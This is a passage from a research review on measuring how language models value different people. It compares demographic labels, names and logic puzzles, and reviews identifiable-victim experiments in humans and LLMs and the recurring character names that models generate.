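Claude Haiku's errors suggest why. It picked one of the two families in 62% of these unanswerable questions when it saw nationalities and in 59% when it saw names, so it guessed almost as often. But the share of its guesses that matched the stereotype fell from 73% to 58%. Since random guessing would give 50%, the lean toward the stereotype shrank from 23 to 8 percentage points, about a third of its original size. We would expect this if Haiku recognized the nationality from about a third of the names and otherwise guessed at random.

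Stating the nationality made the models more biased, which is the opposite of what guarded answers would produce. Prior exposure to the benchmark cannot easily explain the result either. Pelosio and colleagues note that some models may have trained on the original questions, but this should have helped them with the labelled version.

The drop may be larger or smaller for other groups. People in different countries often share names, and Pelosio and colleagues mention that "Mohammed" is common in Britain, so a name may indicate nationality less reliably than gender or religion. The questions also test what a model assumes about people, and those assumptions may not affect whose recovery it prefers.

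### Identity hidden in a logic puzzle

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) argue in *Moral Safety in LLMs* that explicit demographic labels make models look fairer than they are. On their account, a label resembles the fairness tests used in training, so it triggers the behaviour that training rewarded. When a model has to infer the group, this effect is weaker and its decisions become less fair.

To test this, they adapted 100 everyday dilemmas and gave them to 14 models. In one, a teacher must decide whether to report a friend who bullies students. Human annotators marked which option was better for the person described, here the friend, regardless of which was better overall. Each model first decided with no demographic information. It then read about four people, A to D, and decided again, assuming that one of them was the friend.

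In the labelled version, the prompt stated each person's gender and ethnicity or religion. In the puzzle version, the model had to work these out from clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian." Shafiei and colleagues then calculated how often the model abandoned a decision that had favoured the described person (the rate against) and how often it switched to one that favoured them (the rate in favour). They left out Cohere's Command R7B, which gave no valid answer to 91% of the labelled questions.

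Replacing labels with hard puzzles raised the average rate against by 4.4 percentage points, from 10.3% to 14.7%. The rate in favour rose by only 0.9 points, from 12.4% to 13.3%.

A model that solved the puzzle incorrectly would be responding to the wrong identity. To check for this, Shafiei and colleagues had the models state everyone's gender and group. Twelve of the 13 models got both right for more than 93% of people in the hard puzzles, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did so for 91%. The failures were all unreadable answers except for four mistakes by Gemini 3 Flash. Leaving out the failures did not change the results, so wrong inferences cannot explain the shift. Puzzles have an advantage over names here, because a person's group can be proved from the puzzle but not from a name.

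### Did the missing label cause the shift?

The control leaves open whether the puzzle changed the task in other ways. Shafiei and colleagues argue that a general disturbance should raise both rates equally, while their results are uneven. But the imbalance depends on text in the main prompts that describes the negative consequences of each option. Without that text, the rate against rose by 3.6 points and the rate in favour by 2.8, averaged over the eight demographic groups. This looks much more like the puzzle made answers less stable in both directions.

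The shift also differed little between groups. The rate against rose by 4.4 points for men and 3.9 for women, and by 4.5 for White people and 3.3 for Black people. Hispanic people had the largest increase, 5.7 points. If labels triggered special care towards groups that often face discrimination, removing the labels should have hurt those groups most. In the notation for fitted utilities, most of the shift resembles a change shared by all cues rather than a group effect.

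The puzzles also list the possible genders and ethnic groups, then add clues about who is Asian and who is a woman, which arguably draws more attention to the demographic words than a plain label does. If such words trigger careful behaviour, the puzzles should trigger it too.

A decision against the described person also does not clearly show that the model places a low value on that person. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person is the wrongdoer, like the teacher who bullies students. Reporting the teacher harms the teacher, but it may show concern for the students.

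### The same dilemmas with names

Names offer a better test of the proposed explanation because they remove the labels without adding a puzzle. Shafiei and colleagues ran all 14 models with first names in place of the labels. They also gave six models a version that combined the names with an irrelevant puzzle about favourite numbers and letters. The table shows the net score for these six, which is the rate in favour minus the rate against, averaged over all groups:

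| Model | Labels | Demographic puzzle | Names | Names and irrelevant puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | +8.2 | −17.5 | +10.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.7 | −10.2 | −4.3 | −5.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | +7.4 | +1.5 | +9.4 | +10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.1 | −2.1 | −8.3 | −1.4 |
| Ministral 8B | +6.5 | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | −4.9 | −15.5 | −22.3 | −14.4 |

The net score was lower with names than with labels in nine of the 14 models and higher in the other five. For example, it fell by 25 points for GPT-OSS 20B and 27 for OLMo 3 7B, and rose by 11 for Gemma 2 9B. Names preserved the direction of the puzzle effect in eight of the 14 models. Shafiei and colleagues describe this as most models, but chance alone would give about seven.

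Shafiei and colleagues expected that, if visible labels had caused the original shift, the version with names and an irrelevant puzzle would resemble the labelled one. But this version contains no labels, so the label explanation predicts that scores would drop here too. The three small models at the bottom of the table fit that prediction, since their scores fell in every version without labels. Shafiei and colleagues attribute most of the shift in these models to the effort of solving puzzles, but that effort cannot explain why names alone also lowered the scores.

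The larger models, which they consider the clearest cases of a response to labels, fit that explanation less well. DeepSeek and Grok scored about the same with names as with labels, and only the demographic puzzle lowered their scores. Gemini's score fell sharply with names but recovered when an irrelevant puzzle was added to the same kind of names, a recovery that the missing label cannot explain.

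Gemini's scores also depend heavily on the wording of the question. On 20 of the dilemmas, three rephrasings gave net scores of −7.4, −24.8 and +7.4. The sample is small, but differences of this size make it risky to attribute any single drop to the names.

The name list also has only five first names for each combination of gender and group, and they are not matched for class or familiarity. Aisha, Fatima and Omar represent Muslims, but all three are on one of the lists of Black names that Tonneau and colleagues used. The list uses unisex names such as Jordan and Kai for non-binary people, but no reader could tell from these names that someone is non-binary. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* relabelled its equivalent category "unisex" for this reason.

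Shafiei and colleagues report no check of what the models inferred from the names, so this experiment lacks a control like the one in the puzzle version. A drop in the net score could come from the missing label, from other signals in the names or from a model's failure to recognize the group. For the names, they also report only averages over all groups, which show how decisions changed when people had names but not whether a model treated Fatima differently from Emily.

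### What a label can reveal about a name

The two reasons for a difference between labels and names can be written as a pair of equations. Let D be the difference in fitted utility between two groups that a model would show if it recognized both groups and did not guard its answers. Then, approximately,

Label contrast = g × D + W

Name contrast = p × D + N

Here g is the share of D that remains when a label makes the model more careful. p is the share of cases in which the model recognizes the group from a name. W is the effect of the label's wording, such as using "undocumented immigrants" rather than "illegal aliens". N combines the differences between the two names in their other signals, their quirks and their interaction with vividness.

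Even if W and N are both zero, the two contrasts reveal only the ratio of p to g. Take a D of 0.30:

| Situation | g | p | Label contrast | Name contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers, names hard to recognize | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Guarded answers, names fairly clear | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Some of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nationality questions appear to match the first row. The second row is the situation Shafiei and colleagues have in mind, although their results with names do not establish it. In the third row, labels and names agree perfectly, but both understate the difference by half. Such agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the size of a group effect than it seems.

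A clear label contrast that persists when the wording changes shows that a model's choices can depend on the group. This makes an effect of recognizable names likely, but doesn't establish its size. A label contrast of zero is less informative, because g could be close to zero while p is not. Labels also can't be used to measure N, which comes from the names themselves, so the results of Liu and colleagues, who used only labels, cannot show what effect a name's other signals would have.

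Asking a model which group each name suggests gives a rough estimate of p, and the value of p can considerably change how published results should be interpreted. GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life when the outcomes stated the nationality. If it recognized nationality from names 30% of the time and nothing else differed, the utility gap would shrink to 30% of its size and the exchange rate to 10^0.3, or about two. If stating the nationality had also suppressed half of the difference, the rate with names would be 10^0.6, or about four.

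## Experiments that add identifying detail to a victim

Everyone in a name audit has a name, so the vividness effect cancels out. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare an identified person with an anonymous one. Psychologists have done this with charity appeals for more than two decades and have encountered the same confound.

### Identifying someone without describing them

An appeal that identifies a victim nearly always reveals something about them. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, pointed out that even a name can attract sympathy for people with the characteristics it conveys. They therefore identified the victim without giving any information about them.

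In a laboratory experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each started with $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost the money by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money drew the number of a student who had lost it, either before or after deciding how much to share. Students could not learn anything about the recipient from the number, and nobody ever found out who the recipient was. They gave an average of $3.42 when they drew the number before deciding and $2.12 when they drew it afterwards.

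Small and Loewenstein then handed 234 people in Pittsburgh a letter in which a housing charity described four families on a waiting list and asked for money to house one of them. In one version the charity had already chosen the family, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the choice had been made and $2.33 when it had not. A separate group of 42 students rated the family as equally needy, and the charity as equally likely to build the house, under both wordings, which suggests that the wording did not change readers' beliefs about either.

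The effect was about 0.6 in the laboratory and 0.26 in the field, measured as Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers).

In the notation used for fitted utilities, this effect is part of V, with no group effect or other signal mixed in. It is only part of V because nothing helps the donor picture the person. But it also applies to outcome descriptions. "A patient is cured" doesn't specify which patient, while "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured" does, and that alone might raise the outcome's fitted utility even if the model inferred nothing from her name.

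### A small effect that depends on the victim's group

Most later experiments used names and pictures, which reintroduced the confound. Kogut and Ritov, in *The "identified victim" effect*, compared a single sick child with a group of eight. Identifying the single child, mainly by adding a picture, raised contributions considerably, but identifying the group's members made little difference.

*One of us* (Kogut and Ritov, 2007) found that naming tsunami victims increased actual donations only when the appeal was for a single victim from the donor's own country. The effect of vividness therefore depended on the victim's group. An experimenter who named only foreign victims would have concluded that names have no effect.

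The interaction does not always run in that direction. *Altruistic behavior in cohesive social groups* (Ritov and Kogut, 2017) summarizes research on groups in conflict, in which identifying the recipient made people more generous to a member of the opposing group and less generous to a member of their own. *How far is the suffering?* (Kogut, Ritov and colleagues, 2018) found that identification had a larger effect for more distant victims. In its third study, Israeli students who had just earned 10 shekels could donate to a seriously ill student from their own department, university or country. The identified version added only the ill student's initials.

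| The ill student is from the donor's | Not identified | Initials given | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 8.18 | 7.88 | −0.30 |
| University | 7.46 | 7.89 | +0.43 |
| Country | 5.78 | 8.60 | +2.82 |

The amounts are in shekels. With about 36 students per cell, the interaction was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043), so the exact figures mean little. But initials reveal almost nothing about a person's group, so this is one of the cleaner tests with a cue that resembles a name. Kogut and colleagues deliberately kept all the victims within the donor's own nation, which may explain why the pattern differs from the one for tsunami victims.

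The average effect across studies is small. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 (d = 0.10). This may be an overestimate, because the correlation fell to 0.002 when Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the best-known experiment in the field, from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). It compares an appeal for Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, with statistics about hunger in Africa. They found no effect on hypothetical donations, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed.

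A second failed replication is more informative about names. Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, asked 1,835 Americans how much of $5 they would give to sick children. For a single child the averages were:

- $2.85 with no identifying information
- $2.75 with an age, a picture and a common American name
- $2.94 with the same details and a statement that the child was American
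- $2.58 with a Russian name and a statement that the child was Russian

Every identified version used pictures from the same set of eight white children. Adding an American name and a face barely changed donations, while donations to the two labelled children differed by $0.36. That difference could be chance when only single children are compared, but it was statistically significant once Majumder and colleagues pooled single children with groups of eight. If they had tested only the Russian version, they might have reported that identification lowers donations by $0.27, though nationality probably explains most of that drop.

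*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) similarly found no advantage for an individual victim, but in one of its studies the victim's location affected how much people helped.

On this evidence, the group effect is easier to find in people than the vividness effect. Models could still differ from people, because they learn from fundraising letters and news stories whose writers believed that a single named child moves readers. A model may imitate that belief whether or not it is true.

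### Rokia's appeal put to 16 models

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, April 2026) tested this on 16 models from nine developers. Its ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers. In the basic experiment, the model is told that it has earned $5 for completing a survey and may donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It is then given either Rokia's appeal, the same appeal with one of four other African children in her place, or a paragraph of statistics about food shortages in several African countries.

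The models gave identified children $4.06 on average and statistical victims $3.79, a pooled effect size (d) of 0.223. Raiyan describes this as about twice the effect of 0.10 in humans. Eight models gave significantly more to the identified child, two gave significantly less, and two gave the full $5 every time.

The pooled estimate is less reliable than one would expect from the number of answers. Raiyan ran each prompt at two sampling temperatures, and the effect was 0.243 at temperature 0 and 0.096 at temperature 0.7. About three-quarters of the answers came from the higher temperature, so weighting every answer equally would give an overall effect of about 0.13, close to the human average.

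Results for individual models changed even more with the temperature:

| Model | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

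The effects at both ends of the published range are fragile. GPT-5.2 has the most negative effect overall, but it favoured the identified child at temperature zero. Kimi K2.5 has the most positive effect, but it is based on 35 answers. At the higher temperature, Kimi K2.5 always gave $5 to the identified child and $3 to the statistical victims, so d is undefined there because the answers did not vary.

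The repeated runs also appear to have added little. Thirteen models have 100 answers each at temperature 0.7, or 50 per condition, so their average donations could be any multiple of two cents. All 26 averages are multiples of 20 cents, as we would expect if each condition had five texts and each text drew the same answer in all ten runs. If so, the effect for a single model is based on about ten texts, however many times Raiyan sent them, and the reported p-values are too small.

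Even a precise estimate would not be an estimate of V, because the identified appeal differs from the statistical one in the number of victims, the countries and the amount of personal detail. It also includes a promise that the gift will change the child's life for the better, which the statistical appeal lacks.

### One child against one child

Another of Raiyan's experiments removes several of these differences. The unidentified version describes a child at a medical centre in sub-Saharan Africa who may die of malnutrition and a treatable illness. The fullest version describes one of eight named children from Mali in the same situation, and adds an age, a village or town, a few physical features and a memory of happier times. Donations rose from $3.33 with the unidentified version to $3.59 with the fullest (d = 0.25).

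Of the ten comparisons, this one probably comes closest to measuring the vividness effect. Both versions describe one child in sub-Saharan Africa, so the model does not have to assume a default victim from somewhere else. Using eight children also reduces the influence of any one name. However, the story still adds details about gender, family and looks. The children are also all from one country, so the comparison cannot show whether a child from Ohio would have gained the same $0.26.

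Donations to groups of eight also rose, from $3.13 without identification to $3.59 with eight full stories. Among the human donors Kogut and Ritov studied, the effect had been largely restricted to single victims. When the appeal included full stories, the models gave practically the same amount to a group of eight as to a single child.

Exchange rates depend on the slope of utility against the number of lives, so they depend on how a model responds to numbers. When Raiyan varied the number of hungry children from one to three million, the average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38, which is a negative slope if taken at face value. However, at least one of the texts for a single victim names the child ("a child named Amara, aged 6"), and the texts for larger numbers give no names, so some of the fall may come from removing the name. A model might also give less because it reasons that $5 achieves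 little against a famine, which would not show whether it would prefer three million children to be fed.

### What makes the effect grow or shrink

Fitted utilities come from direct comparisons, so it matters whether seeing both victims together changes the result. Raiyan reports that joint presentation roughly halves the effect, based on comparing average donations across separate prompts. But when the models had to divide one $5 budget between Rokia and a general fund for the food crisis, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. That $1.19 gap is far larger than the $0.16 gap between the two appeals shown separately. A forced choice is more like the divided budget, so it might well amplify a preference for the identified person, much as direct comparison amplified the preference for women's CVs in Rozado's hiring experiment.

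The effect also depended on whether and how models were instructed to reason. Without instructions to reason, d was 0.15. It rose to 0.41 with instructions to think step by step about the situation and the most effective use of the money. With instructions to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare, the effect disappeared (d = −0.05). Raiyan suspects that ordinary step-by-step reasoning builds up sympathetic justifications, but did not analyse the reasoning texts to check.

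Reasoning may make it harder to separate the effects of vividness and group. Mazeika found that reasoning moved the exchange rates between nationalities closer to 1. If reasoning generally weakens group effects and strengthens vividness effects, the two changes could cancel out, leaving a named patient's utility the same with and without reasoning. This is only a possibility, because the findings on group and vividness come from different models and tasks.

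Instruction tuning also seems to increase the effect. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B had a d of 1.38, compared with 0.47 for the base model. Raiyan attributes the increase to training on human feedback, which may reward sympathetic answers. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general claim, and the 8B pair does not allow a useful comparison because the tuned version always gave $5 and the base version often failed to answer in the required format.

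Explaining the effect to the models did not remove it. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people who learned about the bias gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones. In Raiyan's experiment, the explanation left donations to the identified child unchanged and cut donations to the statistical victims by $0.18, which widened the gap. Raiyan treats the two results as closely parallel, but donations fell for different victims in the two studies.

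Raiyan also had the models rate their feelings, and reports that ratings of distress accounted for 27% of the link between identification and donations. The models gave these ratings after stating the donation, so the stated amount may have influenced the ratings. Kogut and colleagues raise the same concern about their human donors.

### Six steps from an anonymous child to Rokia

The basic experiment adds many details at once, but Raiyan's gradient adds them one at a time. Raiyan used 6,148 answers to find out which step changes donations.

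| Version | What it adds | What else the addition can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person or child in need | |
| 2 | Seven years old | How vulnerable the victim seems |
| 3 | A girl | Gender |
| 4 | The name Rokia | Likely region, ethnicity, religion and class |
| 5 | From Bamako, Mali | Nationality and living conditions |
| 6 | A full story | Appearance, family and personality |

Stating the victim's age raised donations the most, by $0.38. Adding the gender, name and place (a girl called Rokia from Bamako) then lowered donations to $3.27, about the same as for the victim with no details. The full story brought them back to $3.62, close to their peak, so the earlier fall was at least $0.35, nearly as large as the gain from the age.

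Raiyan calls this "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes the child seem like a record in a database, while a story makes her seem like a person again. If so, the vividness effect would fall when attributes are added and rise when a story is added.

A group effect could produce the same dip. "Rokia" is a West African name, and a model that recognizes it can infer roughly where she lives before it reads "Mali". If models give less to African children than to a child whose region isn't mentioned, donations should start to fall at the name. They might then fall only slightly at the place, because the name already suggested it. The gradient can't distinguish this explanation from Raiyan's, because every child who reaches the fourth step is called Rokia. Running the same steps for Emily from Ohio would help, since donations to her should also dip if fatigue is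 the explanation.

The first step adds an age of seven, but the opening version is "a person in need" in Raiyan's description of the method and "a child" in the appendix. With the first wording, adding the age changes a probable adult into a child, so a rise in donations would be expected. With the second, the $0.38 increase comes only from learning how old the child is. The increase doesn't come from identification in either case, because the description could fit millions of seven-year-olds in need.

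Models may also recognize Rokia from the 2007 experiment, which textbooks and articles have retold many times. When Raiyan asked the models about the identifiable victim effect, 94.5% of the answers described it correctly. A model that reads about a seven-year-old Rokia from Mali and a $5 donation could therefore reproduce the famous result or try to avoid it, and it is hard to predict which. Either way, the response would come from this particular name and not from the demographic group it suggests.

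### Crossing distance with identification

Separating vividness from group requires varying both, and Raiyan's last experiment does that. It describes victims in Appalachia in the United States (near), Moldova (middle) or Mali (far), and for each region uses either one child's story or a paragraph of statistics. There were 5,989 answers. The near and far averages were:

| Region | One identified child | Statistics | Identification premium |
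|---|---|---|---|
| Near (Appalachia) | $4.083 | $2.881 | $1.202 |
| Far (Mali) | $3.799 | $2.800 | $0.999 |
| Difference | $0.284 | $0.081 | $0.203 |

The premium is the extra amount that an identified child receives. Subtracting one premium from the other gives what economists call a difference-in-differences:

(4.083 − 2.881) − (3.799 − 2.800) = 1.202 − 0.999 = 0.203

Comparing near with far victims gives the same figure. The identified near child received $0.284 more than the identified far child, but near victims received $0.081 more than far victims even when both appeared only as statistics. The remaining $0.203 appears only when the victims are identified.

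Unlike a comparison of "a patient is cured" with "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured", this design has the advantage of giving each region its own anonymous baseline. The statistics name Appalachia or Mali, so we don't have to guess which group the model assumes by default. If the region shifts donations by the same amount in both formats, that shift cancels out of the premium. A vividness effect that is the same for every child then cancels out of the difference between premiums. The remaining difference reflects the interaction between identification and region, plus anything else that distinguishes the particular children and texts.

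The result suggests that identification and distance both affect donations, and that identification matters far more. Identification accounted for 24% of the variation in donations under Raiyan's measure (partial eta squared), compared with 0.6% for distance. Identified victims in the far region still received about a dollar more than unidentified ones, whereas naming a foreigner did not increase donations in the experiment on tsunami victims. Identification increased donations more for near victims than for far ones, the reverse of what Kogut and colleagues found within one country.

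However, most of the dollar probably comes from describing one child in immediate danger instead of a large population, not from vividness. The statistics describe hundreds of thousands of people who lack health care or food, but the money is requested for "the medical treatment described below", and only the child's story describes a patient in treatment. In the experiment that compared one African child with another, identification added $0.26. A rough comparison of the two results suggests that the difference in the situations described accounts for about three-quarters of the far premium.

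The $0.203 has a weakness too, because much of it may come from one model. GPT-OSS 20B gave the near child $4.53 and the far child $2.76, and Raiyan says that this model largely drives the effect of distance. If all 16 models had equal weight and GPT-OSS 20B treated the two sets of statistics alike, its difference of $1.77 would account for $0.11 of the $0.203, and the other 15 models would show an average effect of only about $0.10.

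A cap on donations distorts the calculation in the opposite direction. Some models, including the instruction-tuned Llama 3, gave the $5 maximum to every identified child. If a model gives $3.20 for the American statistics, $3.00 for the Malian ones and $5 to each child, its premiums are $1.80 and $2.00, so it appears to respond more strongly to the Malian child. Without the cap, it might have given the American child $7 and the Malian child $6, which would reverse the conclusion. Forced choices between outcomes don't cap utility this way, but a similar problem arises when a model picks the same outcome every time.

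The experiment's most serious limitation is that it has only one child per region. Emily is from Appalachia, Katya from Moldova and Rokia from Mali, so the name and the place always change together. The experiment cannot show whether models would give less to a girl called Rokia in Appalachia or more to a girl called Emily in Mali. Anything else specific to one child also counts fully towards the difference between regions.

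The stories are not equivalent either. Emily weighs 35 pounds and has a dog called Biscuit. Rokia weighs 28 pounds and has malnutrition and an illness. On need alone Rokia should receive more, so the $0.284 could understate the models' preference for the near child. On the other hand, a model might rate a donation as more likely to save Emily. The regional statistics differ in a similar way, with 50,000 children seriously ill in Appalachia and more than 500,000 in Mali and its neighbours.

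"Near" and "far" also depend on where the respondent is. A model does not live in the United States, and the prompt only casts it as a study participant who earns dollars. The gap could reflect a guess about how a typical American participant would answer, since the model is instructed to give a person's natural reactions. In *Utility Engineering*, where no participant was mentioned, GPT-4o placed Nigerian lives far above American ones.

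Donation requests also describe someone who still needs help, while "Fatima Hassan, 40, is cured" describes someone who has already been helped. If models give more to identified children because the stories describe suffering, much of that effect could disappear when the outcome is a recovery. It would be more likely to persist in outcomes such as "Fatima Hassan, 40, dies of pneumonia", where it would lower the fitted utility instead of raising it.

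## The names language models write into descriptions

In Raiyan's last experiment, the name and the place always changed together because each region had only one child. The same problem can arise when a researcher asks a language model to draft the outcomes, which is faster than writing 500 by hand. A model asked for 50 pieces of good news about people may well give those people names, and the names then affect the fitted utilities even though the researcher didn't choose them.

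Nobody seems to have published a count of the names in a set of outcomes that a language model drafted. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning data, the texts that developers use to adjust a trained model. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet, while writing such data for an earlier project, put a Dr. Elena Rodriguez into material on five unrelated subjects. The rest of the evidence comes from fiction and invented biographies.

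### Recurring names and pairs

Brzozowski and Chung asked nine versions of Claude, one of Gemini and several of GPT to invent experts. They used 30 prompts for a single expert and 30 for a pair, but gave some GPT versions only the single-expert prompts. They then counted the names in the answers.

| Model family | Most common name | Highest rate, one person | Usual partner | Highest rate, both names |
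|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | n/a |

They also asked Claude and Gemini for trios. Claude Opus 4 included Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and a woman called Amara together in 20% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 never included an Amara, and the full trio had disappeared by August 2025.

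Brzozowski and Chung say the pairs are far more common than chance would predict. The evidence for this is weak in Claude Sonnet 4, which has the highest rate for the Claude pair. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its answers about pairs and Chen in 30%, so both would appear in 18% of answers if the model chose the names independently. They appeared together in 23%, a difference of fewer than two answers out of 30. The evidence is stronger across all nine versions of Claude combined, with about 26 joint appearances when 13 would be expected from independent choices. Chen also seems to appear mainly in pairs. Sonnet 4 never used the name for a lone expert, but used it in nine of the 30 pairs.

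If a researcher asks a model for two candidates for one kidney and it keeps writing Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, the candidates always differ in both gender and ethnicity, so the fit cannot separate the effect of gender from that of ethnicity.

The Claude pair had nearly vanished by 2026, with rates between 0% and 3% in that year's versions. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to deliberate suppression by the developer, but the counts show only the decline, not its cause. New common names may replace old ones, as Elena Vasquez had earlier replaced Elena Rodriguez, so a list of names to avoid goes out of date quickly.

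Short stories show a similar concentration. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five variants of the prompt "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: "lighthouse", seven occupations, and the names Elias (in 26.5% of stories), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%).

These averages understate the problem for a researcher who drafts with a single model, because each name comes mainly from one of the four models. GPT-5.4-Mini wrote nearly all the stories that used the name Mara, so the name must have appeared in more than half of its stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely used any of the three names but mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models.

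The names do not reflect ordinary popularity. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. For the one model with public training data, Hamilton and Mimno found that only 3.8% of the stories in its later training stages contained any of the 11 words. A researcher therefore has to count the names in a model's output, because neither birth records nor human writing can predict which ones it uses most.

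### Names that follow the role

Repetition alone would be a modest problem. If Marcus Chen appeared in every outcome, his name would add roughly the same amount to each, and comparisons between outcomes would mostly survive. The greater difficulty is that the name depends on what the person does. Voss, in *AI Names*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a character's name 100 times per role, with these results:

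| Role | Most common answer | Times out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Marcus Chen | 100 |
| Protagonist's wife | Eleanor | 80 |
| Woman living in York | Eleanor Hartley | 50 |
| Protagonist's husband | Marcus | 34 |
| Spaceship pilot | Kira Voss | 31 |
| Plumber | Mario Castellano | 17 |

This is a small test of one model with one prompt wording. However, when Brzozowski and Chung tested the same model, it named none of their 30 lone experts Marcus Chen, even though the prompts included an AI researcher and a computer scientist. The model seems to use the name for quite a specific role.

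The plumbers' names varied much more, but the ethnicities they suggested did not. Roughly four in five plumbers had Italian, Polish or Irish surnames, and none had a Chinese one. A researcher who checked only for repeated names would probably miss this pattern.

The form of the name varied with the role too. Claude gave 45 of the 100 husbands a surname, but none of the wives. If a full name makes a person more concrete than a first name alone, the men in such a set would get a larger vividness effect, which would appear in the fit as a difference between genders.

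An older study suggests that models also choose names according to which character needs help. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short texts from five 2023 models for *Laissez-Faire Harms*. Many prompts asked for a story in which one person helps another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. Across the school stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, while Sarah was the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times. In the workplace stories, which included a doctor treating a patient, Maria was in the weaker position 4,087 times and the stronger one 333 times.

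Current models may assign these roles differently. If they do not, the outcomes they draft would tend to have Maria recovering from an illness and Sarah winning a prize.

### When role and group coincide

Suppose a drafted set has 30 outcomes about software developers, all with Chinese surnames, and 30 about plumbers, all with Italian ones. The developers' outcomes have a fitted utility 0.5 higher on average. At least three explanations fit equally well:

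| Effect of being a developer | Effect of the Chinese surname | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A regression with both effects would have no unique solution, because it would contain the same column of data twice, once labelled "developer" and once labelled "Chinese surname". Separating the effects would require data on plumbers called Chen or developers called Castellano. Collecting more answers or adding more developers called Chen would not help.

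A few exceptions make the estimate possible but imprecise. If r is the correlation between role and group, the standard error of the group effect is larger than in a balanced set by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

If 95 of 100 developers and five of 100 plumbers have Chinese surnames, the correlation between occupation and surname is 0.9 and the standard error grows by a factor of 2.3, so the researcher would need about five times as many outcomes for the same precision. The estimate would also depend largely on the ten exceptions, and any peculiarity in those ten sentences would distort it.

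### Attempts to reduce repetition

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared ways to make models vary the names they give characters, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Their main measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. They also checked how many of the first names appear in official name registers.

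| Method | Two characters share a name | Real names, English stories |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most frequent names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Reviewer that rejects overused names | 1.0% | 38% |
| Speculative naming, no record of past names | 0.8% | 43% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0.4% | 44% |

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase could be due to chance. Letting models reason first did not help either.

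Models given a list of banned names stopped using those names but switched to new ones. Google's Gemma 3 replaced Tiber with Hemlock, Ministral 3 replaced Elias with Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters, but after receiving a list it used Zorvath 78 times in about 200 stories. A name like Zorvath or the made-up "Zorvex" would make a patient sound fictional.

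The most effective method, speculative naming, has the model write the story with placeholders for names and then propose five sets of names, each with a probability. A program chooses among the sets, and the strict version rejects names that the model has used too often. Most of the improvement comes from requesting several sets. The method uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as plain generation.

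Speculative naming should reduce the effect of any single name's quirk (Q in the earlier notation), but it probably does much less about the group effect. The model still proposes names to suit the story, so a developer might become David Chen or Kevin Liu instead of Marcus Chen. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured repetition and did not report whether ethnic cues still followed roles. Replacing drafted names with names sampled independently of the outcome directly addresses any link between ethnic cues and roles.

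### Whether a model values the names it writes

If the same model writes the names in the descriptions and later chooses between the outcomes, it could favour outcomes about people whose names it often writes. This would raise the utility of "Marcus Chen, 40, is cured" for reasons unrelated to his ethnicity. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

The closest test is a sentence-fitting task by Bhetwal and colleagues, in which small models leaned towards popular names. But the study measured popularity using birth records, and the names models favour in their own writing differ from the most popular names in such records. In the model-written English stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied, none of the five most frequent names was among the five most popular in the American register.

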